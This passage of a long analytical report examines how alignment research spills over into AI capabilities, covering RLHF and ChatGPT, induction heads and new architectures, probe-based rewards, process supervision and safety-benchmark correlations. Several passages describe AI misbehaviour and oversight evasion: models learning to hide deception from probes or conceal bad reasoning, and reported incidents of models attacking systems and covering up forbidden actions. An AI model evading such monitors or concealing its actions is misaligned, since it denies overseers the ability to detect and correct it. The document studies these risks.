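A crowd of 330 is far from both of the sizes Steiner considered, about 900 times smaller than the 300,000 people working in AI and about 33 times larger than his crowd of ten. It doesn't directly test his figure, because Steiner was asking about one researcher's share of a single subfield, while Christiano was estimating his own share of all progress. The 330 also comes from the share of an unusually influential person, so it can't serve as the crowd size for an average alignment researcher. If Christiano ranked 100th and everyone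 above him contributed at least as much, the top 100 people would have produced at least 30% of the field's progress, leaving the many thousands of others with much smaller shares.

His guess is still a problem for the simplest version of his own argument. In the invented example that opened this report, spillover from all alignment research saved about two days in a decade. He estimates that he alone saved 4.4 days in four years, though some of that came from helping to train language models rather than from RLHF. But the example assumed that an alignment researcher adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, which was plainly wrong for him.

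Christiano doesn't think a few days is a trivial effect for one person to have, but he argues that it did little harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks from AI that losing a week didn't matter much. This defence is different from dilution, and it would fail for a researcher who sped up capabilities by the same few days in 2026, when far more people are working on safety.

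### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He attributed the effect mainly to the fact that anyone could talk to it directly, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka thought good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that training on them would have given developers less control, especially over what the chatbot should refuse to say.

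The InstructGPT experiments included a comparison of this kind. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter model from the first step, which had only learned to imitate the contractors, 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore clearly made people like the answers more. The test is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the contractors also ranked responses to 33,000 prompts that the baseline never used. If they had spent that time writing more demonstrations, the gap might have been smaller.

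Christiano pointed instead to two models OpenAI had offered to customers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained only the second with PPO, and he had seen comparisons showing real but modest differences between them. One commenter who had tried both the older model and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at conversation. Neither observation isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that human reviewers rated highly. Several commenters disagreed about whether that training should also count as RLHF, which would make this a comparison between two forms of RLHF.

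Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave an intermediate answer in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He didn't think one round of training on human-written text would have been enough, because even excellent text may be hard for a model to reproduce. But he thought a team could have got "pretty close" by having people repeatedly edit the model's own outputs and training it on the results. He said this would have been non-trivial and that it resembles reinforcement learning. His answer supports Christiano's claim that there was another way to build a good chatbot, though it also depended on people correcting what the model produced.

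In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a Bing search chatbot known as Sydney, which soon became notorious for insulting and threatening people. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if this was right, Sydney showed that the next best method produced a product a company could not sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

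One commenter supported him, noting that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. RLHF might add little to a typical answer and still prevent the rare disasters that make a company withdraw a product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those models had been through RLHF in the narrow sense.

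Sydney is weak evidence either way. The account of its training was a guess, and Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in running on a newer model and being able to search the web, which let hostile users influence it by planting text for it to find. At most, its failure suggests that careless supervised training was not good enough. Christiano's claim was about training on good dialogues, which Microsoft may not have had.

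### Whether others would have built it soon

Christiano has always thought that someone would develop RLHF sooner or later. He and his colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work published in 2012 and 2014. They described their main contribution as making that approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Researchers had also used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue systems before InstructGPT. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers on feedback and language models, beginning with the trends that preceded large language models.

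Habryka's strongest evidence is that labs focused on capabilities had not turned the published idea into a working method at scale. By his count, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and none of these labs set up its own system for RLHF in that time. Anthropic did, but he excluded it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind was another possible source of the method, since its 2018 research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning rewards from people's feedback and then training agents to pursue them. But the agenda was also aimed at alignment, and Leike had already worked on the 2017 project.

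Christiano replied that Schulman's team would obviously have done this or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman's interview supports the claim that he turned to language models then. It also supports Ngo's recollection that WebGPT led to ChatGPT, since Schulman recalled that the obvious next step after the first version of WebGPT was to make it conversational. Habryka didn't find the example convincing, because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

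The dates give a rough idea of the lead time. OpenAI's larger team began work on language models in 2018, and InstructGPT appeared in January 2022. If a purely commercial team had started when GPT-3 came out in 2020 and taken as long, it would have had a product in 2024, about two years later. It would probably have been faster, because it would have started with better models. Christiano observed that most follow-up work to RLHF had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working later, so a team that waited would have wasted less effort. A lead of several months to two years seems plausible, but only for this one method. Dangerous AI would arrive that much sooner only if the lack of RLHF had been holding it back and no other method would have worked.

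ChatGPT brought the public's reaction to language models forward by a shorter time. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-4's release would have shown people what language models could do if nothing else had, so he preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. The short gap limits the effect of ChatGPT's release date more than the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI used the same training methods on GPT-4. According to Schulman, even the first versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions sometimes gave unhinged answers.

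One commenter tried to use the claim about replacement against Christiano, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no effect on alignment either, and that if they would not have, it was harmful. Christiano answered that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. He valued an early start because it let alignment researchers move on to harder problems and let him steer the field towards a cleaner method. The reply is sound, but it also helps his critics, because if RLHF came early enough to give alignment research a useful head start, companies also had it early.

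### Human feedback since ChatGPT

Later developments show that RLHF remained useful after GPT-3. Patel noted in 2024 that the then-current version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on a rating scale like the one used for chess players, enough to win about 64% of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text. Post-training includes RLHF, but he also mentioned better data and repeated rounds of deployment, so we can't attribute all of the gain to human feedback.

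By 2026, labs also relied heavily on reinforcement learning in which a computer checks answers to math or programming problems. Human ratings are most useful where no such check exists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert explains that developers cannot write down exactly what people want from a model, and considers preference data difficult to replace. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) are still working on the problem that *Efficient feedback* described. Their paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, presents an algorithm that needs much less human data. The algorithm updates the reward model and the language model as people's choices come in, and tracks how uncertain the reward model is.

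This makes it more likely that RLHF was important to the industry, and less likely that Christiano was right to treat it as secondary for long, though he did say its importance was growing. It is weak evidence about how early the work of 2017 to 2020 was. Google DeepMind now has a team improving the efficiency of RLHF, which fits his prediction that commercial researchers would take it up once it mattered to them. It also means that an alignment researcher who improves RLHF today joins many more people than Christiano did in 2017, so the argument that their effect is lost in the crowd is stronger.

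### What one success can prove

RLHF is a poor guide to alignment research in general, because people discuss it for its success. Christiano also hoped to develop methods in which AI systems debate each other or divide up a task, so that people can judge work too difficult to assess unaided. Nobody blames these methods for an investment boom. Christiano expected them to start giving interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but later estimated that he was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

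Suppose RLHF was the only one of 100 comparable alignment projects to have any spillover. If it saved the four to eight weeks implied by Habryka's figures, the average for the 100 projects is between seven and 13 hours. If it saved 4.4 days, the average is about one hour. Someone choosing among the projects without knowing which would have spillover could reasonably expect a small effect. The total for the field is still either four to eight weeks or 4.4 days, because the other 99 projects don't reduce it.

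RLHF is therefore a counterexample to the claim that alignment research never has a noticeable effect on capabilities, but Christiano had allowed for exceptions. Steiner's example does more damage to a version of the dilution argument that infers a technique has little commercial value from how few capabilities researchers work on it. Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, Christiano had doubted that RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, mostly because more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it if it were holding products back. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering, and Christiano says his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially. The inference was unreliable whether or not Christiano made it. Few people outside alignment were working on RLHF for language models in 2019 because they had not yet seen its value.

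## Case histories: interpretability and step-by-step supervision

RLHF became a standard part of commercial chatbots. Capabilities researchers have also taken up other ideas from alignment research, with less clear effects. Academic engineers used Anthropic's interpretability research to design new kinds of language model, a startup began using interpretability to train models, and OpenAI found that giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning improved its mathematics. In each case, other groups were already doing something similar, so the size of the spillover depends largely on how far ahead of them the alignment researchers were.

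### Induction heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a Transformer, components called attention heads let the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, is about induction heads, which continue patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", induction heads make "sat" more likely to come next, and then each remaining word of the phrase in turn.

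This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one records, at each position, which token came just before, so the position of "sat" stores the fact that the previous word was "cat". When the model reaches "cat" again, the induction head in the later layer attends to the position that follows the earlier "cat" and copies the word there, "sat". This needs only a repetition within the text, so it works even on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

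Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. They had good evidence for small models, where in-context learning improved abruptly when induction heads formed during training and got worse when the researchers disabled them. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

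### From induction heads to new architectures

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model avoids this by updating a fixed-size summary with each new token. In 2022 such models needed little computation on long texts but were noticeably worse than Transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason by giving small models two artificial tasks. In the first, which they named after induction heads, a model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, associative recall, it had to remember several pairs and supply the partner of one of them. On the induction task, attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, and guessing would score 5%.

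Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component holds the most recent tokens, and another can keep information for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies their outputs by signals from the current token, which lets it check for a match. It scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on associative recall.

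It also did better on real text. The table shows perplexity for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (earlier design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, and much of that improvement came from the insight from induction heads. Most of the hybrid models' advantage, however, came from combining attention layers with state space layers. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point with H3 and by 0.8 with Gated State Spaces, which weren't designed around induction heads.

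Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They added harder versions of the recall tasks and used them to choose between designs before training on real text. Their layer, Hyena, matched a Transformer of 355 million parameters with about 20% less computing, though in a smaller model the reduction was under 1%. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but it was no faster on texts of a few thousand tokens. The most useful finding for other designers may have been that scores on the artificial tasks ranked models in the same order as scores on ordinary text, so a lab could reject a bad design with little computing.

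Both teams gave interpretability research generous credit. Fu and colleagues chose their tasks because Olsson and colleagues had claimed that the ability to do them explains most in-context learning. The Hyena paper states that it "would not have been possible without" research on the inner workings of Transformers, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about the two papers. But these acknowledgements don't show how long either team would have taken without the help. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had already used associative recall as a test of memory in 2016, so it did not come from interpretability. And much of the H3 paper describes a faster way to run state space models on graphics chips, which is unrelated to induction heads.

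The 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes to about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 20% saving in computing is worth about three months of progress, which is an upper limit on the benefit. Frontier models would have gained those three months only if the saving had held at a thousand times the scale, and the gain would have lasted only until somebody found an equally good design another way.

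### Whether the new designs lasted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but presented them as proof that understanding models better can improve them. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that the H3 and Hyena papers should change nobody's mind much. Other teams had credited interpretability for advances before, and as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept working at larger scale. He saw this as a case of the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight.

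Chan was right about H3 and Hyena themselves, which never displaced attention in a leading model, but their descendants have done better. Tri Dao, who worked on both papers, developed Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023. Mamba simplified H3's design, made what the model retains depend on the input, and, like H3, was tested on an induction task. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from the same year, has three layers of a related design, Gated DeltaNet, for every layer of attention. MiniMax, another Chinese company, built large hybrids but returned to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025, because the hybrids had done worse at multi-step reasoning.

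So by 2026, some strong open models used layers partly descended from H3. Whether the best closed models do too is unknown, because their developers don't disclose the designs. Interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit. Gated DeltaNet combines a feature of Mamba's successor with a 2021 rule for updating memory, which predates the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Hybrids with Gated State Spaces already worked nearly as well as hybrids with H3. The induction heads paper's main lasting contribution is a well-motivated test that takes little compute.

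Several groups were close to the same result. Besides the Stanford team behind H3, researchers at Google had built Gated State Spaces, a group at Apple had proposed an attention-free Transformer, and Bo Peng was developing RWKV, an open-source model without attention. All of them could see that their models lagged behind Transformers, and a test for memory had already been published. A reasonable guess is that Olsson and colleagues saved designers of attention-free models between a few months and a year, and designers of hybrids almost no time.

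Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, takes a much more favourable view of interpretability's effect on capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he lists H3 among the improvements interpretability has produced, and argues that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". One of his examples is how a Transformer tracks the order of tokens. Early methods worked poorly on long texts, and researchers who studied the models' behaviour found replacements that made today's very long prompts possible. He doesn't think the Bitter Lesson counts against such work, because the work removes an obstacle to scaling instead of building in human knowledge.

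Another of his examples, the attention sink, supports him better than H3 does. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see. When nothing is relevant, many heads put most of it on the first token, where it does little harm. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed that a model reading a very long stream of text broke down if it discarded the first tokens and worked well if it kept them. By 2025 this observation about the insides of models had reached a frontier lab, OpenAI, whose gpt-oss models, released that year, give each head a learned way to attend to nothing.

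This can be reconciled with Chan's claim because the two men mean different things by interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis by anyone who wants to know why a network misbehaves. Chan was discussing cases in which a team credits earlier interpretability research for an advance, and he pointed out that people who weren't worried about AI safety also did such research. In the same thread, a list of built-in structures that had survived scaling included better ways of tracking token order, which is the example Potts uses.

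The dilution argument is stronger under the broad definition. If studying attention has improved models many times, most of the people responsible were ordinary machine learning researchers. Xiao's team, for example, wanted to make models efficient. An alignment researcher who studies attention joins a large crowd already looking for the same things for commercial reasons. Under the narrow definition, the crowd is smaller, but very few advances have lasted. Chan cautioned that so few advances of any kind last that a short list of failures is weak evidence about the next attempt, and that a single success could matter a great deal. This caution applies to both definitions.

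Another commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that interpretability does net harm because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people are trying to do it, so any general insight will be used more for capabilities. Someone replied that this doesn't follow. If capabilities are easy to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way may add nothing, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable because the field has none. This reply is a version of the dilution argument that depends on the number of alternatives instead of the number of people. It fits H3 well, since designers had several other ways to process long texts with less compute.

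### Rewards taken from inside a model

H3's designers read about interpretability and built something else. Spillover is more direct when a developer uses interpretability tools in training itself. The startup Goodfire says its research aims to "understand and intentionally design advanced AI systems". Its publications from 2026 cover tracing unwanted behaviour back to training data, predicting before training what a model will learn, and steering models by altering their internal activity. Others cover detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, and using models of biology to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease. The part of the programme about changing how models learn has caused most of the argument.

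*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what Goodfire intends. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to long factual answers than to mathematics because someone has to look up each claim. Earlier studies had found that a model's internal activity often carries information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's wording is confident. Prasad and colleagues used that information as the reward.

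They worked with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, in four stages.

1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or made up.
2. The researchers trained probes on these labels. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One probe found the claims in an answer and another estimated the probability that each was made up.
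3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two further probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the withdrawals and corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted Gemma to make better withdrawals and corrections. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

The reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not of the model in training. This makes it harder for the model to earn rewards by changing its internal activity, although it could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

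The complete system made up 58% fewer claims than the original model, without doing worse on standard benchmarks. Grading a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as grading it with Gemini. But only ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making things up less often. The rest came from inserting corrections into answers while Gemma was still writing them. The corrections made later mistakes less likely, which accounted for 35 points, and fixed the errors they addressed, which accounted for 13. When Prasad and colleagues attached their monitor to the untrained Gemma and inserted its corrections in the same way, they got a reduction of roughly 31%, over half of the full benefit, without any training on the probes.

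A chatbot that makes fewer things up is better aligned and also easier to sell. The general method could contribute more to capabilities, because frontier labs are short of cheap rewards for tasks that a computer cannot check, such as writing research proposals or judging arguments. If probes could supply those rewards, the effect might be far greater than H3's. A result for one behaviour in a 12-billion-parameter model is far from enough to show that they can.

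### The case against training on a detector

Many alignment researchers object to this use of interpretability for a reason that has little to do with speed. They want to keep probes and similar tools "held out", meaning unused in training, so that they can check whether a finished model is deceptive. Training a model against a lie detector may make the model honest, or it may produce lies that the detector no longer picks up, and the detector's output would be the same in either case. Some researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

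Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the induction heads paper, defended the research in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. Researchers accept this when they train on a model's behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to treat its internal activity differently. He thinks experiments should determine whether training ruins a detector. A model usually takes the easiest way to earn its reward, so a probe may survive if behaving well is easier than evading it. He worries more about retraining the probe every few steps, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

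Nanda also argued that nobody has yet shown that interpretability is much use as a held-out test, and that frontier labs were unlikely to adopt these methods soon because changing their training systems would be "a massive pain". Commenters mainly challenged the second point, and one estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Participants also noted that the reward models labs have used for years are much like probes attached to the last layer of a network.

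The commenter also objected that labs have an incentive to use a technique that seems to stop a model from cheating, and expected them to do so if nobody has proved that it hides the cheating. Nanda answered that somebody else could easily run the experiment, and that he would probably assign it to a student himself. That would answer the objection only if labs waited for the result before using the technique.

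### Whether five customers make one supplier important

Nanda doubted that Goodfire planned to sell training methods to frontier labs, partly because there are "only like 5 potential customers". Lead time depends on how many groups could produce the method, and these labs can produce such methods themselves, so one supplier may have little effect on them even though they are few. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have large interpretability teams, and in early 2026 both published work on probes for monitoring models. Nanda mentioned that he, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the nonprofit FAR had all worked on using interpretability in training.

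He also argued that a lab would not pay much more for a method than it would cost to rediscover it, and he expected that cost to be at most about $25 million, and probably far less. If a researcher with computing and support costs $1 million a year, $25 million buys 25 person-years, or six months from a team of 50. The $1 million figure is a guess, but the result fits the other evidence. Goodfire's lead over a lab that already runs probes is probably a few months. Companies that adapt open models and have no interpretability staff might otherwise have waited a year or more, but they are less likely to build the first dangerous AI.

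Goodfire has looked more important to the labs since February than Nanda expected. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches over the summer. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards.

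A price of $5 billion is 200 times Nanda's ceiling, but it would have bought a whole company and its staff, and the reported motive was to explain misbehaviour. The talks are evidence that a frontier lab could not easily match Goodfire's expertise, but not that it wanted rewards from probes. Tom McGrath, one of Goodfire's founders, had argued that frontier labs would make terrible customers for training methods, because each would want exclusive rights and have every reason to do the work itself. He said he would support such methods in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution for keeping a held-out test.

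The small number of labs matters much more for the harm critics have in mind. If Goodfire's research leads one lab to train on its detectors and the detectors stop working, that lab loses a safeguard on some of the most capable models in the world. The loss is just as large however many other people are improving AI. The research's effect depends instead on how many other influences would have led the same lab to do the same thing, and there may be several, since reward models are already so similar to probes.

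Interpretability has also become more valuable as a safeguard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning catches less. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

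The change probably reduces the kind of spillover that led to H3. Broad research into how Transformers work is likely to help people design better ones, while a tool for detecting when a model lies has fewer other uses. One of the commenters on the H3 case had recommended such a focus in 2023 for this reason. But the change also weakens part of Nanda's defence, because a lab that trains against its detectors now has more to lose. In February he could fairly write that interpretability was unproven as a test. By December Anthropic was running monitors based on it in production, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

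### Rewarding each step

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, for example when it guesses or when two arithmetic mistakes cancel out. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so it rewards these solutions as much as sound ones. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. It is appealing for alignment because it trains a model to reason in ways that people have approved, instead of in whatever way gets results. That would matter most for tasks where people cannot judge the result, such as a plan whose effects will take years to appear.

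In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared supervising a model's final answers with supervising each step, using MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps in solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A process reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and its score for a whole solution was the product of its probabilities for the steps. A single doubtful step therefore lowers the score sharply. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.82, but if one of those steps is only 20% likely to be correct, it scores 0.17.

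For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and used a reward model to pick the best. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model trained only on final answers. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments that removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues described the result as a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

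That made it an obvious candidate for spillover, but other groups were close behind or slightly ahead. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper comparing the two kinds of supervision on easier problems. Both gave similar numbers of correct answers, but feedback on the steps led to fewer reasoning errors. In December 2023, a team from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions released Math-Shepherd, which labels steps automatically by checking how often a model reaches the right answer from each one. OpenAI's lead on a large, successful demonstration was probably less than a year. Several of its researchers had been training models to check mathematical solutions since 2021, in a project about improving reasoning, so they might well have tried step-level feedback without any interest in alignment.

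### DeepSeek's results without step-level rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that rivalled OpenAI's best public model at the time, o1. DeepSeek reports that it trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, with rewards that a simple program could compute. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the right format, but not for the individual reasoning steps. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

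DeepSeek tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. General reasoning does not divide neatly into steps. Deciding whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, a model under heavy training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

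These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, and chose not to use it to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among solutions, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra computing. Its earlier work had found step-level rewards slightly better than outcome rewards when training a small model. The advantage of process supervision seems to have shrunk as the scale of training grew, as Chan expects of most clever additions.

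Moonshot AI published its Kimi k1.5 model within days of DeepSeek's R1 and also reported strong reasoning without step-level reward models. Two companies independently reached a similar result by the simpler method, so process supervision was clearly not a prerequisite for reasoning models. It contributed almost nothing to how these companies trained their models. They did benefit from a by-product of the research, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside for testing, which became a standard benchmark. R1 scored 97.3% on it.

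Process supervision was replaceable in a different way from RLHF, because an alternative simpler than the alignment researchers' method turned out to work better at scale. The relevant crowd in 2023 was therefore everyone trying to make models reason by any means, not just the people working on process reward models, and it was large and well funded.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but did not reveal what it rewarded. It credited Lightman and Karl Cobbe, who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, among others, with foundational contributions. They may have used step-level rewards in training, or used them in early experiments and then dropped them, or contributed only what they had learned about mathematical reasoning. How much credit process supervision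 deserves for o1 depends on which of these happened, and public evidence does not show which.

If process supervision was essential to o1, its lead time was that of reasoning models as a whole. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI, and released R1 about two months later, which suggests a lead of two to four months. The true figure could be longer, because o1 had shown competitors that the approach worked, so they could search with more confidence. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret or never built it, DeepSeek might have taken another six months or a year. If process supervision was not essential to o1, its lead time was close to zero, however long competitors would have taken to build a reasoning model.

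Doubts have also grown about how much process supervision helps alignment. Researchers now often want to read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something harmful, which works only if training has not taught the model to hide such plans. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one of Nanda's critics cited OpenAI's own finding that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. Rewarding correct steps in a mathematical proof is less risky than penalising suspicious thoughts, but both train the reasoning that people hope to use as evidence. DeepSeek's simpler method does not reward the model for making its reasoning look good to a grader.

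## Benchmark studies of the overlap between safety and capability

Most estimates of spillover so far rely on guesses about how much a method helped. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed measuring it. They recommend that anyone testing a safety method record its effect on both a safety score, such as how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, and a general capability score, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. They favour methods that raise the safety score and leave the capability score about the same.

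A safety score can rise as a by-product of capability. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher who only built a more accurate classifier could report progress on anomaly detection. To make progress on safety in particular, a researcher has to raise anomaly detection above the level that is normal for a model of that accuracy.

Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can leave building those systems to others, since capabilities work already gets plenty of attention. They therefore see the number of people working on capabilities as a reason to avoid spillover, whereas the dilution argument treats it as an excuse.

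### The *Safetywashing* study

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team for *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which checked how closely existing safety benchmarks follow capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The team's method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
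2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. A model's capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is its rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
3. They tested the models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the rank correlation between each safety score and the capability score. It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

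A single capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results, so it leaves out fairly little. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports a similar figure, 79%, for frontier models. For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and they call any correlation below 0.4 low.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
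|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong in everyday situations) | 0.82 |
| ANLI (reasoning questions chosen to fool older models) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation, graded by a model) | 0.79 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI) | 0.78 |
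| AdvGLUE (coping with altered text) | 0.66 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes between two chatbots) | 0.62 |
| AdvGLUE++ (coping with more heavily altered text) | 0.46 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment in decisions such as loans) | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs (avoiding stereotypes) | 0.29 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak (resisting prompts that get round a model's refusals) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ Ambiguous (not guessing from stereotypes when facts are missing) | −0.37 |
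| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (not repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. These include benchmarks that measure how much people like a model's answers, which is what developers train for with RLHF. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but also more sycophantic, so a model can get better at knowing what is right while getting worse at acting on it. The correlations with capability are strongly negative for WMDP because it is a quiz on hazardous knowledge, and a model gets a higher safety score by answering fewer questions correctly.

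Robustness, Steiner's main example, includes tests at both ends of the table. Scores on older tests with difficult or altered text rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. Image classifiers show the same split, with ordinary accuracy having a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on naturally confusing photographs but −0.42 with accuracy on images that an attacker had altered.

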